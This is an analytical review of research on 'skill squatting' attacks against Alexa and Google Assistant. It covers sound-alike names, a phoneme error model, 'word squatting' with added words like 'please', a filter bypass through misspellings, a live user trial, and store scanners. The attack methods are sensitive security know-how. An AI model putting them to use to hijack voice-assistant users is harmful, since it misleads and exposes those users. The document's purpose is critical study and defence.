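The first experiment estimated only the first factor, and under different conditions from the second, in which the word came in the middle of a request and both names belonged to skills. Kumar and colleagues speculate that Alexa had fewer possibilities to choose from when selecting a skill than when transcribing free speech, which could explain the pairs that worked every time. The same narrowing might also protect a target, because the recogniser may be more likely to write "boil" once that is the name of a skill.

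The results for homophones suggest that expectations of this kind mattered a great deal. "Sell" and "cell" sound identical, as do "boil" and "Boyle", yet the squatting skill received every request for "sell" and none for "boil". Something other than sound must have made the difference, but the researchers could not determine what.

The failure of loud/louder is easier to explain and comes from the second factor. "Louder" is a built-in command, so when Alexa misheard "loud" it turned up the volume instead of opening a skill. Amazon warns developers about such overlaps in *Steps to Avoid Overlaps When Choosing an Invocation Name* (2021), giving the example of "Alexa, play Queen", which may start Amazon Music even if a skill is named "queen". Built-in features can therefore block a squatter, but they can also take requests away from a genuine skill.

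The paper does not report what happened to the requests that failed to start the squatting skill. Some may have opened the target skill, and others may have opened nothing. The difference matters to users, and it would also show how much traffic the target had to lose.

The researchers kept all of these skills in a private developer environment and reported the attack to Amazon. They assumed that Alexa chooses between private test skills as it does between published ones, and in their presentation they called the lack of a live test "a fundamental limitation". In the public store, Alexa chooses from tens of thousands of other names for each request, and some users will already have used the target skill. The percentages are therefore better evidence that Alexa could send requests to a squatting skill than of how many requests such a skill would have received if published.

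### Aiming at a region or gender

Kumar and colleagues also asked whether a squatter could target one group of people. They called this "spear skill squatting", after spear phishing, in which an attacker sends fraudulent messages to chosen victims.

Alexa was more accurate for women (71.9%) than for men (66.6%). Its accuracy also differed between regions, but the paper gives only the result of a significance test, not the size of the difference.

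The researchers then applied the two 50% thresholds to each region separately. They found 46 words that were squattable in at least one region. Of these, 22 were squattable in some regions but not in all, and 11 in exactly one. Dividing the speakers by gender gave 12 words, six for each. They built skills for the 11 regional and 12 gender pairs and compared the hijack rate in the target group with the rate for other speakers. These are some of the results:

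| Pair | Target group | Hijack rate in target group | Comparison rate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fade/feed | Mid-Atlantic | 59.0% | 14.7% | Yes |
| pal/pow | Midland | 65.9% | 37.7% | Yes |
| pin/pen | Midland | 26.3% | 10.0% | Yes |
| dock/doc | West | 97.4% | 81.6% | No |
| full/four | Men | 51.1% | 11.8% | Yes |
| rip/rap | Women | 97.9% | 66.7% | Yes |
| lull/lol | Men | 67.6% | 72.4% | No |

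The paper labels the comparison rate "overall", but it seems to cover only speakers outside the target group, because the rate for full/four is too low to include the men, who were half of the speakers.

In total, 8 of the 11 regional pairs and 10 of the 12 gender pairs differed significantly from the comparison rate. But even with a significant difference, most of an attack's victims can be outside the group it targets. Fade/feed had the largest regional difference, yet if 100 people from each of the six regions asked for "fade", the squatting skill would receive about 59 requests from the Mid-Atlantic, its target, and about 74 from the other five regions combined.

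### What ten speakers per region can support

The significance tests treated each request as independent evidence. If the researchers repeated every request five times, as in the first hijack test, ten speakers would supply 50 requests per pair. But each set of five would use the same recording, so if Alexa responded identically each time, the 50 requests would provide no more information than ten.

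Treating correlated recognition errors as independent makes results look more certain than they are. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated errors that were correlated within groups of five utterances. With the strongest correlation they tried, 95% confidence intervals calculated as if the utterances were independent contained the true value only 76.9% of the time. They solve this by resampling whole groups, such as all the utterances from one speaker, instead of single utterances. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, recommends the same approach.

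How many speakers would be enough? Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number n needed in each of two groups:

n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in error rate to be detected, and σ is how much individual speakers vary. The two z values reflect the tolerated risks of a false alarm and of a missed difference, and they usually add up to about 2.8. For a difference of 10 percentage points and a σ of 0.15, the formula gives about 35 speakers per group. More recordings from each speaker help only a little, because they don't reduce the variation between speakers.

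A single word needs more speakers still, because for each person the attack mostly either works or fails. If it works on one speaker in five, σ is about 0.4. Adapting the formula to compare 10 speakers from one region with the 50 others gives:

δ = 2.8 × 0.4 × √(1/10 + 1/50) ≈ 0.39

On this rough estimate, the study could reliably detect only regional differences of about 39 percentage points or more. Of the 11 pairs, only fade/feed, at 44 points, has a difference that large. The gender comparison can detect smaller differences because it has 30 speakers in each group. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 29 points, which five of the 12 pairs exceed.

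The choice of words is also weak, because a word can count as specific to one region when its error rate is 51% there and 49% elsewhere. The researchers describe their method only as "similar" to that of the first hijack test and don't say whether they again kept separate speakers for testing. If they did, each region had about five speakers left. Otherwise, they tested the words on the same people whose errors they had used to choose them, which would exaggerate the differences between regions.

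The regional words also only loosely match the known dialects. According to Clopper and Pisoni, Midland speech is the least distinctive of the six varieties, while Northern speech has a well-documented shift in several vowels that is clear in these recordings. Yet four of the 11 region-specific words belong to the Midland and none to the North. The pair exterior/Xterior is listed both as specific to New England and as specific to men, though the two names sound the same in any accent. A few individual speakers could produce patterns like these.

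The ten speakers from each region also do not represent the whole region. All 60 speakers were white, aged 18 to 25 and recruited around Indiana University. Half of the Southerners came from the Louisville, Kentucky, area, and half of the Westerners from southern California. The regional results are best read as a list of candidate words to test on more people. Kumar and colleagues were cautious about them too. Park (2018) reported in *Researchers discover "skill squatting" can hijack Amazon Alexa*, an article from their university, that the team would need a larger collection of speech to settle the question.

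### A small vocabulary and one day's recogniser

The compilers of the speech collection chose words to cover English vowels and stress patterns, without regard to skill names. Kumar and colleagues searched more than 23,000 skill names for their 24 squattable words and found only 11 of them, in 31 names. Replacing each word with its most common error gave a possible squatting name for all 31, but the paper reports no tests of these full names. An error in a word spoken alone may not recur in a phrase, where the other words provide context. For example, a recogniser that transcribes "full" as "four" when the word is spoken alone may well transcribe it correctly when the next word is "moon".

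The transcripts also date from a single day in January 2018, and Amazon has had years to change its recogniser since. Better acoustic modelling could remove the ten one-phoneme errors, but not the eight homophones, the two split compounds or the misspelling, because only the written form was wrong in those cases. Only a new measurement could show whether Alexa still makes any of the 24 errors.

Kumar and colleagues considered the size of the collection a core limitation of the study. They did not expect Alexa's errors to carry over to other recognisers, though their method would work on any system that returns transcripts. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues tested sound-alike skill names on Alexa and Google Assistant.

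The method takes a lot of work for an attacker, who would need recordings of many people saying each target name, including brand names that are not in any speech collection. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked for a way to predict errors in new words from the phonemes that Alexa had already confused.

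## Predicting confusable names from phoneme errors

To supplement their recordings of 188 words, Kumar and colleagues downloaded the American recordings on Forvo, a website where volunteers upload pronunciations. These covered 59,403 words, but 68.3% of them had only one speaker, too few to show whether an error is systematic.

To predict errors in other words, the researchers studied phonemes instead of whole words. Alexa had transcribed "luck" as "lock", replacing the phoneme AH with AA, so it may also turn "duck" into "dock" and "cluck" into "clock". An attacker can guess this without a recording of "duck" or "cluck". The researchers used Alexa's transcripts of the 188 words to build a phoneme error model, a table of what Alexa had substituted for each spoken phoneme.

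### Deciding which phoneme went wrong

"Luck" and "lock" have the same number of phonemes, so the changed phoneme is obvious. When the lengths differ, a program needs rules for matching each difference to a spoken phoneme. Kumar and colleagues illustrate their rules with "absentee", which Alexa transcribed as "apps and t".

| Spoken | AE | B | S | AH | N | – | T | IY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
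| **Transcribed** | AE | P | S | AH | N | D | T | IY |

The program first finds the alignment with the fewest errors, as when calculating edit distance. Here the best alignment matches six phonemes and has two errors, a B replaced by P and an extra D.

It then assigns any extra phoneme in the transcript to the spoken phoneme just before it. The D comes after N, so the table records that N can become N D.

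The program records an error for an unmatched spoken phoneme only if the phoneme stands alone, either between two matched phonemes or at the beginning or end of the word, and Alexa dropped it or replaced it with one or two others. B stands alone between AE and S, so the program records in the table that B can become P.

Assigning the D to N is only a convention, because the T after it could equally be responsible. Alexa may also not have confused any sounds, because people often say "and" without its D. It may have detected no D and chosen a common word whose dictionary pronunciation contains one.

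The program discards ambiguous cases, where the spoken and transcribed phonemes can be aligned in several equally good ways. For example, Alexa transcribed "consume" (K AH N S UW M) as "film" (F IH L M). Only the final M matches, and there are ten equally good ways to align the other five spoken phonemes with the other three transcribed ones. Kumar and colleagues add that an error like this may have nothing to do with individual phonemes. Discarding these cases avoids guessing at alignments, but it also means that the table mostly describes errors in which much of the word was transcribed correctly.

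The paper describes a mapping from each phoneme to its possible replacements, and mentions neither probabilities nor a minimum number of occurrences. A rare replacement may therefore count as much as the change from AH to AA. *Hallucination of speech recognition errors with sequence to sequence learning* (Serai, Sunder and Fosler-Lussier, 2021) describes an older framework that did record how often a recogniser turned each phoneme into each possible sequence of phonemes, including an empty one. With counts like these, an attacker could first try the names most likely to be confused.

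### Generating the candidates

To predict errors in a new word, the program looks up its phonemes, replaces one at a time with each alternative in the table, and keeps the results that are English words. For example, "should" is SH UH D. The table lists OW as an alternative to UH, which gives SH OW D, or "showed".

"Duck" is D AH K. Three of the confusions that Alexa showed in the 188-word test would give these results:

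| Confusion | Seen in | New phonemes | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| AH becomes AA | luck/lock | D AA K | dock |
| D becomes T | dime/time | T AH K | tuck |
| D becomes D ER | loud/louder | D ER AH K | none, so discarded |

The method doesn't rank "dock" above "tuck". It also doesn't determine the spelling, because D AA K can be "dock" or "doc". Alexa never transcribed "dock" correctly in the 188-word test, and the researchers paired "dock" with "doc" in the regional test. So a squatter who registered "dock" might receive nothing even if Alexa misheard the vowel in "duck".

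Changing only one phoneme keeps the list of candidates short. If a name has eight phonemes and each has five possible replacements, changing one phoneme gives 8 × 5 = 40 strings. Changing two gives 28 × 25 = 700, because there are 28 ways to choose the two phonemes and 25 ways to replace them. A list that long would be much less useful without probabilities to rank the strings.

### Testing the predictions on new words

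Kumar and colleagues tested the model on the Forvo recordings, leaving out any word that was among the 188. The program produced predictions for 12,869 words. Most of the others probably had none because the dictionary lacked their pronunciation or because no single replacement gave another word. The researchers then submitted each recording to Alexa 50 times and compared its errors with the predictions.

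The predictions were correct for 3,606 of 12,869 words. The paper gives this as 28.8%, but it is 28.0%. The count may be a misprint for 3,706, which would give 28.8%. The paper also describes the set as 17.5 times larger than the original 188 words, although 3,606 is about 19 times 188.

More importantly, a word counted as "correct" if any error Alexa made on it matched any of the model's predictions. The paper does not report how many predictions each word had or how often the matching error occurred. Suppose the model made 20 predictions for a word, and Alexa transcribed the word as one of them in 1 response out of 50. The word would count as correct, but an attacker who picked one of the 20 at random would match only 0.1% of requests on average (1/20 × 1/50). The earlier experiment's standard for a "squattable" word was far stricter.

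The model may have done better than 28% on the words that Alexa got wrong, because the total seems to include words that Alexa always transcribed correctly. No prediction could have been right for those words.

The paper reports no comparison with random one-phoneme changes, so it is unclear how much of the 28% came from the table's data on Alexa's particular confusions. Many recognition errors sound similar to the original word, so any long list of similar words would contain some of them.

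The recordings were also weaker evidence than those in the first experiment. Their quality varied, and most words had only one speaker, so a matching error might reflect that person's pronunciation or microphone. The researchers did not create skills with the predicted names either. As "boil" and "Boyle" had shown, even a transcription error that Alexa makes nearly every time may fail to open the squatting skill.

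The model predicted at least one of Alexa's errors for each of thousands of words that the researchers had not used to build it. It is therefore useful for finding names that may be confusable, but each one still needs testing.

### The 72.5% estimate

The 24 squattable words had given Kumar and colleagues possible squatting names for only 31 skills. With the phoneme model, they estimated that 16,836 of 23,238 skill names, or 72.5%, could "potentially be squatted". (Elsewhere the paper gives the number of unique names as 23,368, which would make the share 72.0%.)

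The 72.5% figure appears to be the share of skill names for which the model could produce at least one candidate. The researchers say they could not validate these potential attacks without more speech samples, so the figure does not mean that Alexa confused 72.5% of skill names with something else.

A high percentage is easy to reach by this measure, because a name with several words offers several chances to find a candidate. Suppose that 35% of words have one, that every skill name has three words, and that the words are independent. The share of names with at least one candidate is then:

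1 − (1 − 0.35)³ ≈ 72.5%

The 35% is an invented figure, used to illustrate how a method that finds nothing for most words can still find something for most names.

Multiplying the estimate by the 28% from the Forvo test to correct it would be wrong, because those recordings were of single words, and the other words in a skill's name can help the recogniser. The 23,238 names were also the store's display names, which can differ from the invocation names users say.

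### Sound-alikes already in the store

Kumar and colleagues also used the model to look for existing skills with confusable names, and found 381 pairs. These pairs involve at most 762 skills, or 3.3% of the store. The word "fact" contributed the most pairs, because Alexa often transcribed it as "facts" or "fax" and the store had many skills offering facts.

The researchers looked at each pair by hand and picked out eight for closer attention. The right-hand column compares their usual pronunciations.

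| Pair | Difference in sound |
|---|---|
| Phish Geek / Fish Geek | None |
| Pie Number Facts / Pi Number Facts | None |
| Flite Facts / Flight Facts | None |
| Cat Fats / Cat Facts | K added |
| Cat Facts / Cat Fax | T dropped |
| Magic Hate Ball / Magic Eight Ball | HH dropped |
| Smart Homy / Smart Home | IY dropped |
| Snek Helper / Snake Helper | EH becomes EY |

Three of the pairs are exact homophones, so the search evidently covered those as well as one-phoneme differences.

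The paper cites only one user complaint about these skills, the review from the Phish fan who got facts about fish. It suggests that the confusion affected at least one real user, but a single review can't show how often this happened.

Kumar and colleagues say they had no clear evidence in any of the eight cases that a developer chose a name to take another skill's users. "Fish Geek" is a natural name for a skill about fish, "snek" is internet slang for a snake, and "Magic Hate Ball" looks like a joke about the fortune-telling toy. "Cat Fax" is more suspicious, since it seemed to do the same thing as "Cat Facts" and came from a different developer. But dozens of developers had published skills called exactly "cat facts", so another skill on the subject is not surprising.

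The researchers concluded that Amazon did not seem to be checking whether new names sounded like existing ones, since all 381 pairs were in the store.

### Errors the model cannot predict

The model misses any error that changes more than one phoneme, and Alexa made such errors repeatedly. In the test of gender-specific words, a skill named "hello" received 66.0% of women's requests for "hill", although HH IH L and HH AH L OW are two changes apart. "Malfunction" and "no function" are three changes apart, yet the squatting skill received 36.0% of the requests from Mid-Atlantic speakers. The model also misses the researchers' own example of "absentee" and "apps and t", in which two changes turn one word into three.

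The model also leaves out stress, because its 39 phonemes carry no stress marks. "Insight" and "incite" both become IH N S AY T, so the model treats them as homophones, although speakers stress different syllables. AH stands for both the full vowel in "luck" and the weak first vowel in "about". The model therefore applies any confusion that Alexa showed with the full vowel equally to the weak one, although the weak vowel is much shorter and quieter.

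The table also ignores neighbouring sounds. People often drop the T in "facts", where it falls between two other consonants, but they rarely drop it at the start of a word. A table that records only that T can disappear would predict that Alexa will transcribe "time" (T AY M) as "I'm" (AY M).

Serai and colleagues measured how much context matters in predicting a recogniser's errors on telephone conversations. They generated about 100 possible transcripts for each utterance and counted how many of the actual errors appeared in them exactly. Two versions of a phoneme confusion table predicted 14.9% and 25.6% of the errors, while a neural network that took in the whole sequence of words and phonemes predicted 48.8%. The gap was smaller on a commercial recogniser that neither method was trained on, where the better version of the table predicted 36.4% and the network 43.4%.

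Examples from the recogniser itself helped much more. In a test on another commercial recogniser, the network's score rose from 49.1% to 74.2% after Serai and colleagues trained it on that recogniser's transcripts, including some on the same subject as the test. A squatter would have a similar reason to collect fresh errors from the assistant they target.

*Graph-Based Phonetic Error Correction of Noisy ASR* (2026) reports that confusions between similar sounds remain "a dominant class" of recognition errors. Its correction method first limits the possible replacements to words that sound similar, much as Kumar and colleagues did, and then uses a language model to choose the one that best fits the sentence. The phoneme model lacks this second step, so it would predict a change from a common word to an obscure one as readily as the reverse, although recognisers tend to favour common words.

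Invented names are a problem because the program needs a pronunciation for the target name before it can change anything, and the CMU dictionary lacks many brand names. Kumar and colleagues call the dictionary their "primary source" of pronunciations but don't explain what they did about missing words. *SkillVet* (2021), a later study of Alexa skills, left out invocation names it had no pronunciation for. Serai and colleagues estimated missing pronunciations, but any mistake in an estimate carries over into the predictions.

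The program also discards every result that is not an English word. Alexa's recogniser was not limited to English words, as "Xcelerate" and "Outshyne" showed.

Finally, the model can contain only confusions that occurred in the 188 words, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. If Alexa often confused two phonemes but happened not to in that small set, the model would not predict that error in any skill name.

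## Testing sound-alike skill names on Alexa and Google Assistant

An attacker can play a target name to the assistant and register the text it produces as a squatting name, without having to predict the recogniser's errors. Zhang, Mi and colleagues tried this in *Dangerous Skills*, the 2019 conference version of their study, with 100 randomly chosen skills from Amazon's store and 100 from Google's. The method needs no pronunciation dictionary and finds errors of any size. It also measures errors on real skill names, whereas Kumar and colleagues had to use a vocabulary compiled for studying dialects.

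### Playing names to the assistants

Asking for each skill by name would have hidden many of the errors. Zhang and colleagues noticed that an assistant could mishear a name and still open the right skill, as long as the misheard version sounded close and no other skill had registered it. A name may therefore work well when a developer tests it before publication and keep working until somebody registers the misheard version.

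To see the errors, the researchers built a helper skill that received the text of whatever the user said, much like "Record This" in the earlier study. They opened it, played the names and saved the text.

The voices came from Amazon's and Google's speech synthesis services and from 20 people fluent in English, 19 of them native speakers. Each synthesiser spoke every name five times alone and five times after the word "open". (The paper's text gives ten of each, but its totals and the researchers' conference slides fit five.) Each person recorded "open" and the name twice for each of the 200 names. The researchers played everything to an Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini from one foot away in a quiet meeting room.

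Saying "open" before a skill name made recognition much more accurate. When Amazon's synthesiser spoke the names alone, Alexa misheard 46% of them, compared with 25% when "open" came first. For human speakers, recognition without "open" was so poor that the researchers did not record the results. The table shows the results with "open", and its human figures are averages per speaker.

| Assistant | Voice | Requests misheard | Names misheard at least once (of 100) | Names misheard every time (of 100) |
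|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Amazon's synthesiser | 125 of 500 | 33 | 17 |
| Alexa | Google's synthesiser | 104 of 500 | 26 | 17 |
| Alexa | Human | 115 of 200 | 69 | 45 |
| Google Assistant | Amazon's synthesiser | 42 of 500 | 12 | 7 |
| Google Assistant | Google's synthesiser | 26 of 500 | 6 | 4 |
| Google Assistant | Human | 21 of 200 | 15 | 6 |

The paper reports error rates for synthesised speech of 30% for Alexa and 9% for Google Assistant. These figures match the share of names misheard at least once. The share of requests misheard was lower, at 23% and 7%. In their talk, Zhang and colleagues compared the 30% and 9% with rates of 57% and 10% for human speech, but the human figures are shares of requests. Measured by requests, Alexa's error rate rose from 23% with synthesised speech to 57% with human speech, a bigger increase than the one presented in the talk. An attacker who tested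 names only with a synthesiser would have badly underestimated how often Alexa misheard people.

The last column makes human speech look worse than it was, because each person said a name only twice. If an assistant mishears a name half the time, independently on each attempt, it will get both of two attempts wrong 25% of the time, but all of five wrong only 3% of the time.

The results also depend on who says the names. In the 2018 version of the study, which tested only five people, the names that Alexa misheard both times averaged 31 per person. In the version with 20 people, the average was 45. Google Assistant's average was six in both versions.

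### Registering what the assistant heard

For each name that an assistant had misheard every time, the researchers created a skill named after the misheard text. They played the original request five times and noted which skill opened. The targets were skills in the public stores, but the new skills stayed in the developers' test mode because publishing more than 60 of them would have taken too long.

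| Assistant | Synthesiser | Squatting names invoked | Requests that opened the squatting skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Amazon's | 10 of 17 | 45 of 85 (53%) |
| Alexa | Google's | 12 of 17 | 63 of 85 (74%) |
| Google Assistant | Amazon's | 4 of 7 | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Google Assistant | Google's | 2 of 4 | 10 of 20 (50%) |

It is unclear what counts as "invoked". The paper's text implies that these skills opened on all five attempts, but ten skills opening five times each would make 50 requests, and the first row has only 45. "Invoked" can't mean "opened at least once" either, because 12 skills could make at most 60 successful requests, and the second row has 63. A rule such as "on most attempts" would fit all four rows. The request counts don't depend on this definition, and they give an overall success rate of 61%, not far from the median of 67.9% for Kumar and colleagues' pairs.

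That rate applies only to names that the assistant always misheard. Out of 100 random skills, the attack worked on 10 or 12 with Alexa, depending on the synthesiser, and on 2 or 4 with Google Assistant. Names that an assistant misheard only sometimes might have added to these numbers, but the researchers did not test them.

For human speech, Zhang and colleagues sampled five vulnerable names per participant and report only that more than half of the squatting skills opened every time. On average, 45 of the 100 Alexa skill names and six of the 100 Google ones were vulnerable. If the same proportion held for all of these, a typical speaker could lose more than 22 Alexa skills and more than three Google ones to squatters.

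But Zhang and colleagues seem to have taken each misheard name from a participant's recordings and then tested it on the same participant. A real squatter has to register one name and hope that the assistant mishears strangers in the same way. Kumar and colleagues had tested their names on new speakers, but Zhang and colleagues report no comparable test.

Some of the successful names show what the method can find that the phoneme error model could not:

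| Target name | Squatting name | Smallest number of phoneme changes |
|---|---|---|
| rat game | rap game | 1 |
| Florida snake quiz | Florida state quiz | 2 |
| rent Europe | read your app | 3 |

The first pair comes from Pascu (2018), *Google Home, Amazon Alexa can be manipulated to run malicious software*, and the other two come from the paper. A model limited to one change would find only "rap game". "Florida state" is also a much more familiar phrase than "Florida snake", so the recogniser's bias towards common phrases probably contributed to that error. Google Assistant always transcribed "entrematic opener" as "intra Matic opener". The phoneme model would have discarded that result because "Matic" is not an English word.

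The squatting skill failed to open in the other 39% of requests, even though its name exactly matched the assistant's earlier transcription. This may be because, as with "boil" and "Boyle", the assistant was now choosing among registered names, including the target's, instead of transcribing free speech. The outcome can also vary for the same pair of names. For *SkillFence*, Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022) submitted a sound-alike of a fitness skill for Amazon's review, and the reviewers' request opened the genuine skill in one round and the sound-alike in another.

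A later test suggests that an odd spelling can be a disadvantage. Lentzsch and colleagues played 36 pairs of confusable names from the American store to Alexa in a synthetic voice. In 28 pairs, the same skill opened on both of the researchers' accounts. Among homophones and spelling variants, that skill was usually the one with the accepted spelling, such as "snake facts" over "snek facts". However, those developers had picked their own spellings, while Zhang and colleagues' method starts from a spelling that the recogniser has already produced.

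### Adding a word to the name

A squatter can also use a name that the recogniser transcribes correctly. Suppose one skill is called "sleep sounds" and another "sleep sounds please". A polite user who says "open sleep sounds please" wants the first, but the request contains both names in full.

Zhang and colleagues found that when a request matched more than one skill name, both assistants chose the longest match. This rule makes sense when developers aren't trying to deceive users, since someone who says "tell me funny cat facts" probably wants the skill called "funny cat facts" and not "cat facts". It fails when the extra word is one that people add out of habit.

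The researchers call this "word squatting". In their talk, they compare it to how internet routers forward data. If several entries in a router's table match an address, the router uses the most specific one. This is safe because the address is in a fixed place in each packet and contains nothing else, but a spoken request has no fixed boundary between the skill's name and the words around it.

To find out which words people add, the researchers surveyed 105 Amazon Echo owners and 51 Google Home owners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Only 13% of the Echo owners and 14% of the Google Home owners said they used only the plain form, such as "open Sleep Sounds".

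The researchers then chose ten skills from each store and built four squatting skills for each target by adding "please", "my", "the" or "app" to its name. They used a synthetic voice to play requests containing the extra word. The table shows the results and the share of owners who reported using each word.

| Added word | Echo owners who had used it | Squatting skills opened on Alexa | Google Home owners who had used it | Squatting skills opened on Google Assistant |
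|---|---|---|---|---|
| "please" at the end | 64% | 10 of 10 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| "my" at the start | 29% | 7 of 10 | 20% | 0 of 10 |
| "the" at the start | 20% | 10 of 10 | 14% | 0 of 10 |
| "app" at the end | 26% | 10 of 10 | 20% | 10 of 10 |

On Alexa the attack worked in 37 of 40 cases, far more reliably than the sound-alikes did. An attacker doesn't need to find a name that the recogniser gets wrong, so nearly any skill could be a target. But the attack works only on users who say the extra word.

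Google seemed to filter out names with suspicious additions, though it had missed "app". The researchers got past the filter by misspelling "please" as "plese" and "my" as "mai", and all ten squatting skills opened for each misspelling. These names combine the two methods, since the extra word exploits the longest-match rule and the misspelling is a homophone that the filter didn't catch. A recogniser would normally spell "please" correctly, which wouldn't match "plese", so the result suggests that Google Assistant either compared sounds at some point or favoured registered names while it transcribed.

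The survey probably overstates how often people say "please". Its first question listed phrases to tick, with "open Sleep Sounds please" at the top. The researchers recognised this risk and also asked people to write their own examples of requests for skills they used. In these, 50% of Echo owners and 41% of Google Home owners included "please" at least once. This is better evidence, but people wrote their examples after seeing the list, and Echo owners gave nearly five each on average, so the share of actual requests that contain "please" could be much lower than 50%.

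The survey also found that 28% of the owners had opened a skill they did not intend to open. The owners weren't asked why, so these cases may include misheard names, duplicate names and people who said the wrong thing.

It is hard to tell whether assistants still use the longest match. *Sok* (2024), a survey of attacks on voice-controlled systems, describes the rule as typical, but it relies on Zhang and colleagues' work for this and adds no new test.

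### A trial with real users

Zhang and colleagues published four squatting skills in Amazon's store to learn whether people at home would end up in the wrong skill, which experiments in a meeting room can't show. Their target was "Sleep and Relaxation Sounds", the most reviewed skill in the store in November 2017, which users open by saying "sleep sounds". One squatting skill copied this invocation name exactly, and the others added a word to it.

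All four skills played sleep sounds, as users would expect, but offered only nine, compared with the target skill's 63. They also greeted users differently from the target, so that people could notice they had opened the wrong skill. The researchers designed the skills not to collect private information and deleted any that users gave by accident. The privacy policies disclosed the research, though few users are likely to have read them before using the skills.

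The researchers also published a fifth skill as a control, "incredible fast sleep", whose name nobody would confuse with the target's. If people were opening the squatting skills by mistake, they should behave differently from people who had opened the control on purpose. These are the figures for three weeks of use, with the last four columns showing averages per user:

| Invocation name | Users | Requests | Sessions quit immediately | Sessions quit without playing a sound | Requests the skill could not handle | All requests |
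|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| incredible fast sleep (control) | 200 | 1,254 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 6.12 |
| sleep sounds | 109 | 1,171 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 1.59 | 10.18 |
| the sleep sounds | 144 | 1,248 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 8.49 |
| soothing sleep sounds | 294 | 3,141 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.28 | 10.44 |
| sleep sounds please | 325 | 3,179 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.11 | 9.58 |

The best evidence that people opened the squatting skills by mistake is that they left immediately between five and 12 times as often as users of the control. This is what one would expect if they heard an unfamiliar greeting and realised they were in the wrong skill.

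Requests that the skills could not handle are weaker evidence. Users of the squatting skills made two to three times as many of these requests, on average, as users of the control, but they also made more requests overall. Unhandled requests made up 12% to 16% of all requests to the squatting skills, compared with 9% for the control.

More than a fifth of these failed requests, over 200 in all, were for sounds that the target offered and the squatting skills did not. Some of them probably came from people who knew the target and thought they were using it. But the target's 63 sounds covered much of what anyone might ask a sleep skill to play. The paper doesn't give the same share for the control, which would show how often people asked for such sounds without having the target in mind.

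The control differs from the squatting skills in more than confusability. Hardly anyone would say "incredible fast sleep" without having seen the name, but "soothing sleep sounds" is a natural request even from someone who has never heard of any particular skill. People who made such a general request may have been quicker to leave the skill. This explanation works less well for "sleep sounds please" and "the sleep sounds", which are hard to interpret except as the target's name with an ordinary word added.

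The number of users alone is weak evidence of successful squatting, since the control had more users than two of the squatting skills. But "sleep sounds please" attracted three times as many people as the exact copy of the target's name. An exact copy competes with the target for every request, while Alexa should choose the longer name whenever somebody says "please". Nobody outside Amazon knows how many people asked for the target in those three weeks, so the share who reached the squatting skills instead can't be calculated.

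The study's totals don't agree. The table adds up to 1,072 users and 9,993 requests, including the control, but the text beside it gives 9,582 requests. The paper's introduction reports 2,699 users and 21,308 commands in a month from four skills, and Pascu quotes the researchers attributing the same totals to five skills. The extra week or so in the month is unlikely to explain the gap by itself, because it would have had to bring in more new users than the first three weeks combined. The larger figures may come from a different period, but the paper doesn't say so. Only the table separates the squatting skills from the control.

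Some users asked the skills to open another skill or control the television, apparently believing they were talking to Alexa itself. Zhang and colleagues also studied how a malicious skill, once opened, could exploit this confusion by impersonating the assistant.

The four squatting names in the trial did not rely on recognition errors. The researchers also published two skills with sound-alike names: "smart gap" on Amazon's store, aimed at "smart cap", and "walk log" on Google's, aimed at "work log". Both passed review, but the paper gives no usage figures for either, so it is unknown whether anyone opened one by mistake.

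## Measuring how alike two names sound and scanning skill stores

To catch sound-alikes such as "smart gap" before publication, a store would have to compare the sound of each new name with that of every existing one. Zhang and colleagues built a scanner that does this and ran it on the skills in Amazon's and Google's stores in November 2017.

The scanner also looks for names that contain the extra words people use in requests. It builds variations of each name by adding 11 prefixes, such as "my", and six suffixes, such as "please". The researchers took these from their survey of smart speaker owners. They had first tried software that paraphrases sentences automatically, but an assistant might not still treat the result as a request to open a skill.

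### From spelling to phonemes

The scanner looks up each word of a name in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary. The dictionary lacked 1,564 (17%) of the 9,120 different words in the invocation names. For these, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict phonemes from letters (grapheme-to-phoneme conversion).

Such a network trains on words paired with their pronunciations. It can learn, for example, that "ph" usually stands for F, or that a final E often changes the vowel before it, as in "hat" and "hate". The researchers used a long short-term memory network, which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. They ran it on the vocabulary of GloVe, a Stanford dataset, and added 2.19 million pronunciations to the dictionary's 134,000. They don't report how often the predictions were right. A single wrong phoneme can make two identical-sounding names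 look different, or hide a real difference.

Researchers still combine a dictionary with a neural network. *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a program that looks words up in the same dictionary and uses a network for words the dictionary lacks. The program also estimates each word's part of speech, which helps it choose a pronunciation for spellings that have two, such as "live". A two-word skill name gives the program little grammatical context for that estimate.

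### The cost of each phoneme change

Zhang and colleagues used a weighted phoneme distance because replacing one vowel with another usually alters a word's sound less than replacing it with a consonant. They derived the weight of each change from 9,181 pairs of alternative pronunciations in the CMU dictionary, assuming that a change matters less if it often separates two accepted pronunciations of the same word.

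"Tomato", for example, can be T AH M EY T OW or T AH M AA T OW. The researchers aligned each pair with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which finds the cheapest path through a table like the earlier one for "luck" and "lock". For "tomato", the path has five matches and one substitution. The cost of replacing phoneme a with phoneme b is:

WC(a, b) = 1 − [SF(a, b) + SF(b, a)] / [F(a) + F(b)]

WC stands for weighted cost. SF(a, b) is the number of times the paths replace phoneme a with phoneme b, and SF(b, a) is the number of times they do the reverse. F(a) and F(b) are how many times each phoneme appears in the paths. For an insertion or deletion, "none" takes the place of one phoneme.

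Suppose AH appears 1,000 times and IH, the vowel of "hit", appears 600 times. Suppose also that the paths replace AH with IH 90 times and IH with AH 70 times. With these invented counts:

WC(AH, IH) = 1 − (90 + 70) / (1,000 + 600) = 0.9

The formula assigns a distance of 1 to two phonemes that never replace each other and 0 to matching phonemes. Because it adds both directions together, the distance is the same whichever name is the target, although recognition errors often occur mainly in one direction.

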